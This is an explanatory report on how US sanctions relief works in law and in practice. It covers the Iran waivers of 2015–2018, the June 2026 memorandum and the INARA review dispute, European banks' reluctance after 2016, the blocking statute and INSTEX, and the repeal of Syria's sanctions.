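Congress made some Iran sanctions easier to lift than others. The Iran Freedom Support Act of 2006 wrote several of President Clinton's executive orders on Iran into statute, much as the 1996 act did with the Cuban embargo, but it let the president terminate those sanctions after notifying Congress.

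### Were the waivers a repeal in disguise?

In May 2015, two months before the parties finished the deal, the lawyer Tyler Cullis argued in Just Security's *Guest Post* that the president already had ample power to carry it out. Cullis wrote that Congress had included the waivers so that a president could settle the nuclear dispute. Presidents had also used their discretion before, leaving the Iran Sanctions Act unenforced for its first ten years. The Treasury reportedly reached a similar conclusion in a study it never published.

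Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, did not want to get involved in the question. "However he does it, that's his problem," he said of Obama at New York University that spring.

Estreicher and Menashi, both law professors, argued that Obama had broken the law. In their view, Congress let presidents waive sanctions for particular people, companies or transactions, but a president could end the sanctions as a whole only by certifying that Iran had changed in the ways the statutes listed. They said Obama could not certify that, so he combined waivers to reach the same result. They compared this with the Steel Seizure case of 1952, in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills. On their reading, Truman lost because he had replaced Congress's plan for handling labor disputes with his own.

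The argument is strongest for the Iran Sanctions Act, which allows waivers "on a case by case basis" for nationals of a particular country. That is hard to read as permission to suspend the sanctions for everyone. The Iran Freedom and Counter-Proliferation Act, which accounts for most of what Obama waived, is looser. It lets the president renew a 180-day waiver repeatedly, as long as Congress receives a report each time.

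Congress's conduct also supports Cullis's position. In May 2015 it passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA), by 98 to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. INARA barred the president from waiving statutory sanctions while Congress reviewed a nuclear deal. Jaffer, who was the act's chief architect as a lawyer on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's staff, says the waiver authority was restored once the review ended. Congress would have had little reason to suspend the power temporarily if it thought the president did not have it.

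No court settled the claim that Obama had in effect repealed the sanctions. Trump later restored them by revoking the waivers, which undercuts the claim, since no president could have revived a repealed law that way.

### The way out in 2018

On 8 May 2018 Trump gave his Treasury and State secretaries 180 days to restore all the sanctions the United States had waived or lifted. OFAC revoked General License H on 27 June and began winding down the trade in carpets, food and airliners. In August Trump issued a new executive order, and the last sanctions returned on 5 November. The same discretion let him phase in the sanctions by giving eight buyers of Iranian oil, including China, India and Japan, six-month exceptions, which the State Department declined to renew in April 2019.

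The president did not have to show that Iran had broken the deal before reimposing sanctions. According to Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (2026), inspectors had verified Iran's compliance up to that point. Iran had shipped out 98% of its enriched uranium and poured concrete into the core of a reactor that could have made weapons-grade plutonium. Iran would need years to refill the stockpile and could not repair the reactor core, while Washington could withdraw its sanctions relief in a day.

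Cullis had regarded this as an advantage in case Iran cheated, and had also expected licences to reassure companies more than waivers did, because waivers expire and licences need not. The distinction made little difference, as Trump's administration revoked the waivers in May and the main licence seven weeks later.

Relief also lasted only as long as the president kept renewing the waivers. Trump had campaigned against the deal but renewed them through his first year in office, partly under pressure from outside the administration, and each renewal made him answerable again for a policy he opposed.

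Jaffer blames Obama for much of this, arguing that the decision to shut Congress out and rely on a political commitment deprived the deal of legitimacy and made withdrawal easy. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen".

Trump could leave the deal so easily because the sanctions relief was revocable, but Obama's only realistic alternative was probably no deal. With 58 senators against it, Obama could not have got a treaty or a repeal of the sanctions. A treaty might not have kept Trump in the deal anyway. In 2019 he took the United States out of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the Senate had approved in 1988. Even if Congress had repealed the sanctions, Trump could have used his emergency powers to impose new ones.

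### A guarantee that no president could give

President Biden kept all of Trump's sanctions in place while negotiating a return to the nuclear deal. When the talks began in 2021, Iran demanded a guarantee that the United States would not walk away again. The administration replied that it could not constitutionally give one, and Iran's foreign minister then asked Congress for a commitment. This account comes from Mr. Sanctions' *Asking Claude's Opinion* (2026), a blog post summarising an AI model's answer, so it is weak evidence for the details.

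The waiver laws let whoever is president decide whether to waive sanctions, and a president cannot legally bind a successor's decision. Biden could therefore promise only what he would do while in office.

The blog post favours having Congress approve such deals by simple majority, as it did for the 1972 SALT I arms agreement with the Soviet Union. Approval would make withdrawal more embarrassing, but withdrawal would be illegal only if Congress also changed the sanctions laws. INARA provided for a vote to approve a deal, but Cullis pointed out that Congress had attached no new powers to a resolution of approval. Even a yes vote in 2015 would not have repealed any of the 17 provisions.

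The eight-year date for seeking repeal fell in October 2023, more than five years after the United States left the deal. In April 2024 Congress instead passed several new Iran sanctions laws. Two of them, one on oil and one on missiles, have termination conditions much like those in section 401.

Relief can also stop without any announced change in the law. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, the United States approved moving $6 billion of Iranian oil money from South Korea to Qatar, to be spent on humanitarian goods. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, American and Qatari officials reportedly agreed to keep Iran from spending it. The money still appeared to be in Qatari banks in 2026.

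### The memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a three-page memorandum of understanding. It gave them 60 days to negotiate a final deal. The United States made three main promises about sanctions, besides releasing frozen funds:

- Treasury would "immediately" issue waivers for Iranian oil exports and for the banking, insurance and shipping they require.
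- The United States would impose no new sanctions while talks continued, and Iran would leave its nuclear programme as it was.
- As part of the final deal, the United States would "terminate all types of sanctions" on Iran, on an agreed schedule.

The last promise went much further than the JCPOA, which had left the terrorism, missile and human rights sanctions in place. It also exceeded Trump's powers, Orde Kittrie, a former State Department lawyer, argues in the International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). The memorandum did not mention missiles or human rights, and the final deal did not seem meant to cover them. Unless Iran changed its conduct on both anyway, Trump could not make the certifications required to terminate those sanctions. He might be able to waive them, but only Congress could end them,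 by repeal or perhaps through a treaty.

American officials seem to have known that a president could waive the sanctions but not repeal them. When they read the draft to journalists, they described it as waiving sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). But the text Iran's president signed contained the word "terminate". The law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) warned clients that many of the central promises depended on further executive action, review by Congress and in some cases new legislation.

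### Did the 2015 review act apply?

INARA does not expire, and it covers any agreement "related to the nuclear program of Iran" that commits the United States to act, binding or not. The president has five days to send Congress the agreement, an assessment of how well the United States can verify compliance, and a certification that it meets American non-proliferation goals. Congress then has 30 days to review it. During those roughly 35 days, the president may not waive, reduce or refrain from applying statutory sanctions under the agreement. The oil sanctions are largely statutory, so INARA conflicted with the promise of immediate waivers.

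The administration sent Congress the memorandum on 18 June but apparently no assessment or certification. That day Vice President JD Vance said that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had written an opinion on the question, and that officials felt "quite confident" they could lift the sanctions temporarily without Congress. By the end of June the administration had apparently not shown the opinion to Congress or the public.

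Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once headed that office, had already reached the opposite conclusion in Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions*. Since the opinion was secret, he had to guess at the opposing arguments. One was that the memorandum merely scheduled talks about the nuclear programme. Goldsmith answered that Iran had promised, with immediate effect, to develop no nuclear weapons and to keep its programme as it was. Another was that INARA interferes with the president's exclusive power to conduct diplomacy. He knew of no Supreme Court decision that lets a president ignore the conditions Congress attaches to a statutory power because they hinder a negotiation.

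Goldsmith thought the administration's best argument might be that INARA covers only the 2015 deal, which parts of the act mention. But its main duties fall on "the President" and apply to any nuclear agreement with Iran. The 2026 appropriations laws further weaken the argument by barring the use of certain funds to implement an agreement with Iran in violation of INARA. That ban would have been pointless if INARA had lapsed with the 2015 deal.

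Just Security's article welcomed the memorandum and urged Congress to repeal INARA, which it called a straitjacket, but still concluded that the act applied. Kittrie, who thought the memorandum gave away too much, agreed that it applied. Without the Justice Department's reasoning it is impossible to be sure, but the published arguments weigh heavily against the administration.

Goldsmith also correctly predicted that this would not stop Trump. Congress would have needed veto-proof majorities to reject the memorandum, and hardly anyone had legal standing to sue.

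### Fifteen days of oil relief

General License X, the 60-day oil licence of 22 June, let buyers pay Iran in US dollars. Iran had not sold oil for dollars since 2007, according to ABC News' *What to know about Treasury Department's temporary license for Iranian oil sales* (2026).

The licence also had to cover sanctions unrelated to the nuclear programme. After the United States left the JCPOA, the Treasury designated Iran's central bank and oil ministry under its terrorism powers, so it now had to authorise dealings with organisations on its terrorism list. The licence did not authorise dealings with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that runs much of Iran's energy sector. As Alpert (2026) explained in *Expert Q&A*, this left practical barriers to many sales.

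In *Treasury License for Iranian Petroleum Is Unwise and May Be Inconsistent* (2026), published by the Washington think tank FDD, Kittrie and a former Treasury official estimated that the licence freed 67 million barrels of stranded oil worth $8–9 billion and restored exports worth up to $120–135 million a day. At that rate, new exports would have been worth about $2 billion at most over 15 days, compared with roughly $8 billion over the full 60 days.

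The administration had not formally suspended the Iran Sanctions Act or the 2012 sanctions on central bank dealings. It was just not enforcing them, which the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA) also forbids during congressional review. A foreign buyer was therefore relying on a licence of doubtful legality and on the administration's decision not to enforce the sanctions.

In late June, Iran resumed firing on ships in the Strait of Hormuz amid disputes over its frozen funds and other parts of the memorandum. OFAC revoked the licence on 7 July, and the next day Trump said he considered the memorandum "over". The replacement licence froze payments to blocked sellers, so Iran could have delivered a cargo legally in June and been unable to access the payment in July.

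The dates show how much of this INARA would have changed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Congress received the memorandum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 June | The administration sends Congress the memorandum | 0 |
| 22 June | OFAC issues General License X | 4 |
| 7 July | OFAC revokes it | 19 |
| 17 July | The wind-down period ends | 29 |
| 18 July | INARA's review period would have ended | 30 |
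| 21 August | General License X would have expired | 64 |

The licence, including its wind-down period, began and ended while INARA barred relief. If Trump had followed Goldsmith's reading, Iran would have had no relief from statutory oil sanctions before the memorandum collapsed. In practice, the law did not delay the relief, and renewed fighting ended the relief. Receiving the oil licence within days did not keep Iran in the deal, though Iran was still waiting for its frozen funds.

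The promise to terminate all sanctions depended on a final deal. The 60 days ran out in mid-August without one, so the promise never reached the point where the law would have blocked it. Even a deal would have left much to do. Alex Zerden, a former Treasury official, told Semafor in June that fully unwinding the sanctions was "a long way away" because the legal changes were complex and companies would also have to be willing to return.

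### Since August

The administration began announcing new Iran sanctions on 10 July and stepped them up in August under the name Operation Economic Outcast. By 2 December it had sanctioned a further 185 entities, 66 individuals and 31 vessels, bringing the total since February 2025 to 1,700 (Shalal 2026, *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working*). An official said that more measures were coming. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States would not relent until Iran understood that it would "never be allowed to obtain a nuclear weapon". If Iran satisfied Bessent, it could get waivers, but it would still be far from meeting the conditions of section 401.

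The Iran Sanctions Act may lapse without any finding about Iran's conduct. As the law stood in August, it expires on 31 December 2026. Its expiry alone would do little for Iran's oil trade, because the 2012 sanctions on foreign banks that deal with Iran's central bank have no end date.

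## Iran: why banks stayed away after sanctions were lifted in 2016

After the JCPOA's sanctions relief took effect on 16 January 2016, European banks could legally deal with Iran's central bank and most of its commercial banks, but most large ones still refused to. Nine months later, no London bank would open an account for the Iranian embassy's daily expenses, Ali Vaez and Thomas Pickering wrote in Crisis Group's *Effective Sanctions Relief on Iran for Sanctions' Sake* (2016).

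Keatinge and Berger (2015), in *Implementing the Iran deal*, found that the European banks and insurers they interviewed before the sanctions ended already had little interest in returning to Iran. Banks had cut off their Iranian clients after 2011, including some they could lawfully have kept, because refusing everyone was simpler than judging each case, which they would have to do again if they returned.

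### One payment, from the bank's side

Suppose that in spring 2016 a German engineering firm asks its bank to finance a €10 million sale to an Iranian car-parts maker and collect the payment. The sale is lawful because the JCPOA has lifted the secondary sanctions on Iran's car industry, but the bank's compliance officer still has much to worry about.

One worry for banks is that most dollar payments pass through banks in New York. Until November 2008, the US Treasury let American banks pass such payments through for Iranian parties. Moarefy (2016) explains in *Partially Unwinding Sanctions* that the Treasury then withdrew this permission and the JCPOA did not restore it. So if any part of a deal is in dollars, such as a freight bill, the bank may break the American trade embargo even if no American firm takes part in the sale.

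Invoicing in euros solves that for a German bank with its own euro accounts, but not for everyone. In the Washington Institute's *One Year Post-JCPOA, Not Post-Sanctions* (2016), Katherine Bauer, a former Treasury official, wrote that her banking contacts had told her the major European banks were clearing euros only for their direct clients. Banks outside Europe that owed Iran money in euros were struggling to pay it.

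The officer also has to find out who owns the car-parts maker. The JCPOA left in place sanctions on foreign banks that deal with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which has interests across the Iranian economy and often hides them. In March 2016 the Treasury described how Mahan Air, an airline it had sanctioned for working for the Guards, bought equipment through a chain of companies that never named the airline as the real buyer. The bank can ask the car-parts maker for a list of shareholders, but it cannot easily check the answer.

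From 2006 the US Treasury sent officials to banks around the world to warn them that nobody doing business in Iran could be sure who they were dealing with. By the end of 2008 more than 80 banks had cut back their Iranian business.

Money-laundering rules apply with or without sanctions. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 set up in 1989, writes the international standards and publicly names countries that fall short. Its findings have no legal force, but banks use them to decide where to operate. In late 2015 it had Iran in its highest risk category. The United States had separately named Iran a "primary money laundering concern", and Congress had written that label into law. Some laws passed after the financial crisis also made individuals criminally liable for compliance failures, according to the Government of Canada's *Iran in the Era of Financial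 War*, an essay on sanctions relief. The person deciding on the German firm's request could therefore be at personal risk.

Past fines also made banks wary of Iran. In 2012 HSBC paid US authorities $1.9 billion for breaking money-laundering and sanctions rules. Standard Chartered paid $327 million the same year, plus $340 million to New York State's financial regulator and later another $300 million for failing to fix its controls. BNP Paribas settled for $8.97 billion in 2014 and accepted limits on its dollar clearing in New York for a year. According to Turner's chapter in Gordon's volume, banks had paid more than $15 billion in all before the JCPOA. Some settlements also forbade the bank to take on new "high-risk" business, which ruled out Iran whatever the JCPOA allowed. Others left the bank open to prosecution if it broke the rules again. HSBC had signed a five-year agreement of this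 kind in December 2012, so it still faced that risk in 2016.

Finally, the sanctions might return before the Iranian buyer had paid. The EU's new legislation promised "adequate protection" for contracts signed while relief was in force, but when Keatinge and Berger wrote, the EU had not explained what that meant. Republicans in Congress said openly that they would look for other ways to put pressure on Iran. *The Devil is in the Detail*, a paper from the London think tank RUSI, pointed out that a later administration could put the same Iranian companies back on the sanctions list under terrorism or human rights powers.

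### The bank's sum

Suppose the bank handles $500 million of Iranian trade finance a year and earns a 1% fee, or $5 million. Extra checks on owners and payments cost $2 million, which leaves $3 million to weigh against the risks above. These figures and the chances of a fine in the table below are invented, but the two largest fines are real.

| What goes wrong | Fine | Chance in a given year | Expected loss per year | Profit after expected loss |
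| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One mistaken payment, which the bank reports itself | $10 million | 5% | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| A serious failure, with a fine like HSBC's | $1.9 billion | 0.5% | $9.5 million | −$6.5 million |
| A serious failure, with a fine like BNP Paribas's | $8.97 billion | 0.1% | $9.0 million | −$6.0 million |

The expected loss is the chance of a fine times its size, so the bank breaks even when that chance equals its annual profit divided by the fine. On a profit of $3 million, the break-even chance is about 0.16% a year (1 in 630) for a fine like HSBC's $1.9 billion and about 1 in 3,000 for one like BNP Paribas's. No compliance officer could honestly promise a risk that low in a country where owners hide their stakes in companies.

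The large figures may not have applied to a careful bank, because BNP Paribas had knowingly disguised payments for years, most of them for Sudan. A bank that checked its Iranian clients properly and made one mistake was closer to the first row, where the business is profitable. Adam Szubin, the Treasury's senior sanctions official, told banks that the Treasury would not penalise an accidental Iranian payment through New York if the bank was honest about it. The RUSI researchers doubted that this would reassure bankers much, since regulators had fined banks even for missteps that the banks had disclosed themselves.

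The calculation also comes out differently for a small bank. Suppose it earns only $0.5 million from Iran, has no American branch and could lose at most $20 million to US authorities. It breaks even at a 2.5% chance of a fine, about sixteen times the risk the large bank could tolerate. In July 2017 a committee of the Iranian parliament asked how small European banks could do business with Iran when large ones, under the same regulations, could not. It answered that the large banks feared American penalties, which is consistent with this calculation. Farhad Rezaei, writing for the Atlantic Council that year, quoted a German banker who called it an easy choice between "huge interests in the US" and "complicated and risky ones in Iran".

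The table leaves out two costs. One is losing access to dollars, which would hurt a large bank more than almost any fine. The other is the startup cost. If the large bank spent $6 million on staff and systems, it would need two years of Iranian profit to earn that back, even with no fines. Trump left the deal less than 28 months after the sanctions ended.

### Kerry goes to London

American officials tried to reassure the banks, but they began late. The EU had published the text of its legislation months ahead, while the United States released full guidance only on the day the sanctions ended. Confusion had already caused problems in October 2015, when a company that supplies sanctions-screening software mistook the date governments had to start preparing relief for the date relief began. For a short time, some banks therefore did not flag Iranian names that were still under sanctions.

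After January 2016 OFAC published hundreds of pages of guidance and sent staff abroad to explain it, but it was slow to process licence applications. The average processing time had risen from 71 to 88 business days over the previous year, excluding the half of applications still waiting. Vaez and Pickering attribute the delays partly to staffing and partly to habit, since an office that had spent years discouraging business with Iran now had to encourage it. OFAC took nearly eight months to approve the Boeing and Airbus sales, although aircraft were a centrepiece of the agreement.

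In May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met representatives of major European banks in London and encouraged them to take lawful Iranian business, but few did. *How International Anti-Money Laundering Norms Are Frustrating Iran Sanctions Relief* (Stein, 2016) reports that Kerry also told European companies not to "use the United States as an excuse" for staying away.

HSBC's chief legal officer, Stuart Levey, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the bank had "no intention of doing any new business involving Iran". Levey had earlier led the US Treasury office behind the campaign to get banks out of Iran. He found it very odd that Washington was urging foreign banks to do what American banks still could not lawfully do. He added that nobody had retracted the old warnings about Iranian finance or given any assurance about how American regulators and prosecutors would later view the business.

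Levey had a point. The secretary of state does not control the bodies that fine banks. New York's regulator had fined Standard Chartered on its own authority, and the Justice Department decides for itself whom to prosecute. Kerry had described the checks a bank needed as "just normal due diligence", but FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, later advised that Iranian business called for enhanced due diligence, a stricter standard. A bank that relied on Kerry's description would have fallen short of what the Treasury expected.

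In July 2016 the Treasury arranged a meeting in London between global banks and Iran's central bank. In October OFAC clarified that foreign banks could handle Iranian business in dollars as long as the payments did not pass through the United States. This removed some doubt about using dollars that banks already held abroad, but Iranian payments still could not clear through New York.

The Obama administration could have gone further by restoring the pre-2008 permission for dollar payments, or by giving banks a written promise about honest mistakes. Moarefy's paper explains why it was reluctant. The US trade embargo stayed in place to put pressure on Iran over terrorism and missiles, and much of its force came from foreign banks' fear of violating it. Reassuring the banks enough to bring them back would have weakened the embargo. Obama's officials had promoted the deal to Congress by stressing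 that the embargo would survive, which limited what they could offer Iran.

### What came back and what didn't

The results differed a great deal from one kind of business to another.

| Kind of relief | Starting point | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oil exports | About 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011, down to 1.1 million in 2013 | Over 2 million a day by late 2016 and near the 2011 level by early 2018 |
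| Frozen reserves | About $120 billion out of reach in 2012 | About $50 billion that Iran could freely use, by the US Treasury's estimate |
| Bank links | Nearly all cut by 2012 | 200 small banks reconnected by June 2016, but hardly any large ones |
| Aircraft | 200 ordered | 16 delivered |

Oil exports recovered fastest and relied least on banks. Refiners in Asia and Europe already knew Iranian crude, each cargo was a separate sale, and a buyer who worried about the future could stop ordering. Access to Iran's frozen reserves depended mainly on governments and central banks. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew estimated in 2015 that Iran could use $50 billion of them, because the rest was either committed to projects, many of them Chinese, or lent out and unlikely to be repaid.

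Iran got much less of the business that required banks to commit for years. The 200 small banks were a real gain, but Rezaei reported that such banks could issue letters of credit (a bank's promise to pay a seller) of only $10–20 million each. Iran's government wanted $50 billion of foreign investment a year, which would have taken 2,500 letters of $20 million. In a January 2018 survey of multinational executives, 79% said their company had delayed plans to enter Iran over the previous two years. These executives were already active in the country, so the survey missed companies that had given up altogether.

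The legal change happened in full, but the share of firms that returned varied by sector. This outcome also affected how Iranians saw the legal change. In December 2016, most believed that the United States had lifted the sanctions it had promised to lift but was preserving their effects by other means. By January 2018, polls found that a majority thought it had not lifted them all.

### Washington's fines, Tehran's banks

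Iranian officials said the United States had failed to deliver, and paragraph 29 of the JCPOA gave them some support. In it, the United States and the EU promised to avoid policies "specifically intended" to harm normal trade with Iran. Moarefy takes this as a sign that Iran expected at least some real economic recovery, beyond the end of particular laws. Stein thinks Kerry had probably already done more than the text required. The two views are compatible because the United States had promised not to obstruct trade, without guaranteeing that it would happen.

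Bauer objected to measuring relief by the confidence of foreign banks, because that held Washington responsible for risks Iran had created. Iran had not brought its banks up to international standards, had long used deception in lawful as well as unlawful transactions, and kept testing missiles. Vaez and Pickering, who were far more sympathetic to the deal, also blamed Iran for corruption, weak banks full of bad loans, and jailing dual nationals such as the businessman Siamak Namazi on what they called phony charges.

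Bauer also wanted more sanctions on the Guards' companies and missile suppliers, arguing that each new listing would show banks whom to avoid. New listings did help banks already in Iran find safe clients, but they also reminded banks still deciding whether to enter that a client could be sanctioned overnight. In July 2017 the Trump administration added 18 names to the sanctions list just after certifying that Iran was complying with the deal.

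The banks' behaviour gives some evidence that fear of US penalties mattered more than concerns about Iran's banking system. In June 2016 FATF suspended the countermeasures it had urged against Iran, in return for a plan of reforms, and a year later it extended the suspension. Large European banks still stayed away, which suggests that FATF's view of Iran was not the main obstacle. Small banks were more willing to deal with Iran, though they faced the same Iranian banking system. The most obvious difference was that they had less to lose in the United States. The small banks may have been less careful, but Rezaei quotes a French banker who said the bank had dropped certain operations because it feared fines like BNP Paribas's.

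Iran's conduct mattered too. A bank's expected loss was the chance that a payment would turn out to be illegal multiplied by what that would cost the bank. Iran largely determined the chance and the United States determined the cost, so either could have reduced the expected loss. Several Iranian banks, including Melli and Sepah, which had once been favoured for illicit payments, announced that they would stop serving the Guards. But the Guards and their allies fought the reforms, Iran never finished the FATF plan, and in February 2020 FATF restored its countermeasures in full.

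More help with the FATF reforms might have made a difference. The United States would not give Iran technical assistance because it expected trouble in Congress, and European governments that wanted to help could not get clear guidance on whether American rules allowed it. Moarefy proposed letting Iranian banks prove themselves through international inspections, similar to those at Iran's nuclear sites. This seems the most promising idea from the time because it would have reduced the risk of violations instead of asking banks to ignore it, though it could not have protected anyone from a change of president.

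### Sound caution and overcompliance

Overcompliance sometimes happens because a firm has misread the law, but Turner also counts refusals "based on a rational calculation of risk". Clearer guidance can correct a misreading, but it does little to persuade a bank that understands the rules and has still judged the business too risky.

A better way to tell overcompliance from sound caution is to ask whether any fact about the client could have changed the bank's answer. If the German bank turns down the car-parts maker because it can't trace the shareholders, it is being careful, and a firm with a clear owner would get a different answer. The London banks' refusal to open an account for the embassy nine months after the sanctions had ended looks much more like overcompliance. So does the practice among banks in Dubai, Hong Kong and Singapore of turning customers away because they hold Iranian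 passports, even though the US embargo does not apply to Iranians living abroad.

HSBC is harder to classify. It refused all Iranian clients, and nothing a client did could have changed that. But it was under threat of prosecution, so it had good reason to avoid a business in which one hidden owner could be enough to reopen its case. When many banks refuse for sensible reasons, a country can be left with almost no banks willing to serve it.

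Blanket refusals also made the underlying risk worse. When banks cut off Iran in 2012, they stopped processing payments for food and medicine, which the sanctions exempted. Importers turned to opaque middlemen in Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, as the Government of Canada essay describes. By 2016, compliance officers reviewing Iranian companies saw practices those companies had adopted while no respectable bank would serve them.

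### Europe tries a law and a payment channel

After Trump restored the sanctions in 2018, European governments wanted to keep their firms in Iran and the deal alive, and they had two tools for doing so.

The older one was the blocking statute, a regulation the EU adopted in 1996 in response to the Helms–Burton Act on Cuba and the first American secondary sanctions on Iran. It forbids European firms to comply with the American laws listed in its annex, lets them sue for losses those laws cause, and bars European courts from enforcing American judgments based on them. The EU added the restored Iran sanctions to the annex on 7 August 2018, the day the first of them took effect.

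The blocking statute now made it illegal for a European company to leave Iran because of US sanctions, but its penalties were much weaker than the American ones. The maximum fine in Germany was €500,000, while American authorities could impose billions or cut a bank off from dollars. A company could also say it was leaving because Iran had become unprofitable, which the sanctions had made true.

In 2017 the French oil company Total signed a contract to develop part of Iran's South Pars gas field. In May 2018 it announced that it would leave unless it got a specific American waiver, saying that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing and that it had spent less than €40 million on the project. It got no waiver and left. In November SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries most international payment messages, cut off some Iranian banks, although it too was subject to the blocking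 statute.

In December 2021, the EU's highest court interpreted the blocking statute in a case over Telekom Deutschland's cancellation of phone and internet contracts for Bank Melli's Hamburg branch. The court held that a firm may normally end such a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it acted to comply with American sanctions, it has to prove otherwise. The judges also told the German court to weigh the potential losses to Telekom, whose parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The ruling gave Iranian clients a way to contest cancellations in court, but it didn't help Iranian companies find new banks, because the statute's penalties don't force European firms to take on Iranian clients.

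The other tool was INSTEX, a company that France, Germany and Britain set up in Paris in January 2019 so that trade with Iran would not need payments between European and Iranian banks. It offset payments for exports to Iran against payments for imports from Iran. For example, a German company might sell €1 million of medicine to an Iranian hospital while a French company buys €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian exporter. The French company would pay the German one through INSTEX, and a sister organisation in Iran would arrange for the hospital to pay the pistachio exporter.

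Offsetting payments through INSTEX depended on trade running both ways in similar amounts. Europe had mainly bought oil from Iran, and European refiners stopped buying it when the sanctions returned, leaving little to offset. The founders, who were wary of the risk themselves, also limited INSTEX at first to food, medicine and medical equipment, which the American sanctions already exempted.

INSTEX completed its only transaction, a shipment of medical goods worth about €500,000, in March 2020. Its shareholders, which by then included several more European governments, decided to close it in March 2023 and blamed Iran for blocking further deals. Iran had wanted a channel that covered oil, and had little interest in one for goods it could in principle already buy. Both complaints were fair. The Canadian essay, written before INSTEX had done any business, welcomed it as the first real attempt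 by governments to deliver relief when banks would not, but nobody has yet built a channel that works.

### Two weeks of lawful oil

The 60-day oil licence of June 2026 tested the banks again. Its terms were more generous than the relief of 2016 because they allowed payment in dollars. ABC News reported that a day after the licence came out, the Treasury had issued no accompanying guidance.

European banks had little choice, because the UN and the EU had restored their own sanctions on Iran in September 2025 and European law still forbade purchases of Iranian oil whatever OFAC allowed. Other banks could choose, but the lawyers who advise them expected most to stay out. Adam Smith, a former adviser to the director of OFAC, thought that single deals closing within the 60 days might work but that traders could struggle to find a willing bank, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Face Compliance-Related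 Headaches From Iran Deal* (2026). *Undoing the 'tangled nest' of Iran sanctions won't be easy or quick* (Shalal and Gardner, 2026) noted that victims of attacks could still sue companies under a 2016 law for aiding terrorist groups. An OFAC licence does not protect against such lawsuits. Juan Zarate, who had helped design the Treasury's campaign against Iranian banks, told Shalal and Gardner that "you can't just flip a switch" after years of warning markets about Iran.

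Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent acknowledged on 30 June that Iran had found no buyers for its oil beyond China because others feared the consequences, according to *Bessent Says Iran Oil Sales Still Limited Despite US Waiver* (Sputnik, 2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its account fits other reporting. Mukherji (2026), in *Asia treads cautiously on Iranian oil exports despite US sanctions waiver*, found that some Asian governments were weighing the chance of renewed war before committing themselves.

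Indian refiners, once among Iran's biggest customers, had ordinary commercial reasons to wait besides fear. They usually arrange purchases two to three months ahead, as Sumit Ritolia of the data firm Kpler explained in The Pioneer's *Indian refiners unlikely to rush for Iranian oil* (2026), so a licence shorter than that could mostly help only buyers already in the market. They had also stocked up early during the war. Iranian crude was more expensive than Russian crude, with traders offering it at $4–5 a barrel below the Brent benchmark while Russian crude sold at $6 below. Even if all banks had agreed to handle the payments, India would probably have bought little in those weeks.

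Longer relief might have brought more business. *Indian state refiners ready for Iranian oil if US extends waivers*, a Bloomberg story carried by IranOilGas Network, reported that India's state refiners were talking to sellers of Iranian oil about deliveries from September, in case Washington extended the licence. OFAC revoked the licence on 7 July, the date of the story, so a bank that had stayed out missed about two weeks of fees.

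The United States has since resumed warning banks against dealing with Iran. On 23 November it sanctioned more than two dozen Iranian exchange houses, front companies and their staff (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran's Global Shadow Banking Networks*). The same day, FinCEN published an analysis that identified nearly $15 billion of financial activity from January 2025 to August 2026 with possible links to Iran's hidden banking networks (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*). Banks will still have that analysis if Washington lifts sanctions on Iran again and asks them to return.

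## Syria: Congress repeals its sanctions, 2025–2026

Congress can lift sanctions quickly. On 13 May 2025 President Trump promised to lift US sanctions on Syria. Seven months later Congress repealed the Caesar Act, which penalised foreign firms for doing business there, and on 24 August 2026 the State Department took Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Russia had waited 18 years for a comparable vote. Congress had set out to punish the government of President Bashar al-Assad, which rebels overthrew in December 2024. Their leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, was president by the time Trump made his promise.

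### Six layers of sanctions

The United States first sanctioned Syria in 1979, when it put the country on its list of state sponsors of terrorism. It added trade restrictions in 2004, partly over Syria's occupation of Lebanon, and froze officials' assets in 2011 after Assad's crackdown on protesters, according to Al-Monitor's *What US sanctions on Syria remain as Shibani, Barrack hold talks?* (2026). Most of the dates below come from a government fact sheet, OFAC's *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2026).

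| Layer | What it did | How it ended | What could bring it back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorism list, 1979 | Restricted aid, arms, exports and financial dealings | Removal, 24 August 2026 | A new listing by the Secretary of State |
| Syria Accountability Act, 2003 | Restricted exports | Waivers, 30 June 2025 and 24 August 2026 | An end to the waivers |
| Six executive orders, 2004–2011 | Blocked government property and banned most business | Revocation, 30 June 2025 | A new order |
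| Chemical weapons sanctions, 2013 | Barred US aid, government credit and bank loans to the state | Waivers, July 2025 and September 2026 | An end to the waivers |
| Terrorism listings of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), Sharaa's former rebel group | Made support for the group a crime and froze its assets | Removal, 8 July 2025 and 24 August 2026 | A new listing |
| Caesar Act, 2019 | Penalised foreign firms | Repeal, 18 December 2025 | A new statute, though an emergency order could do much the same |

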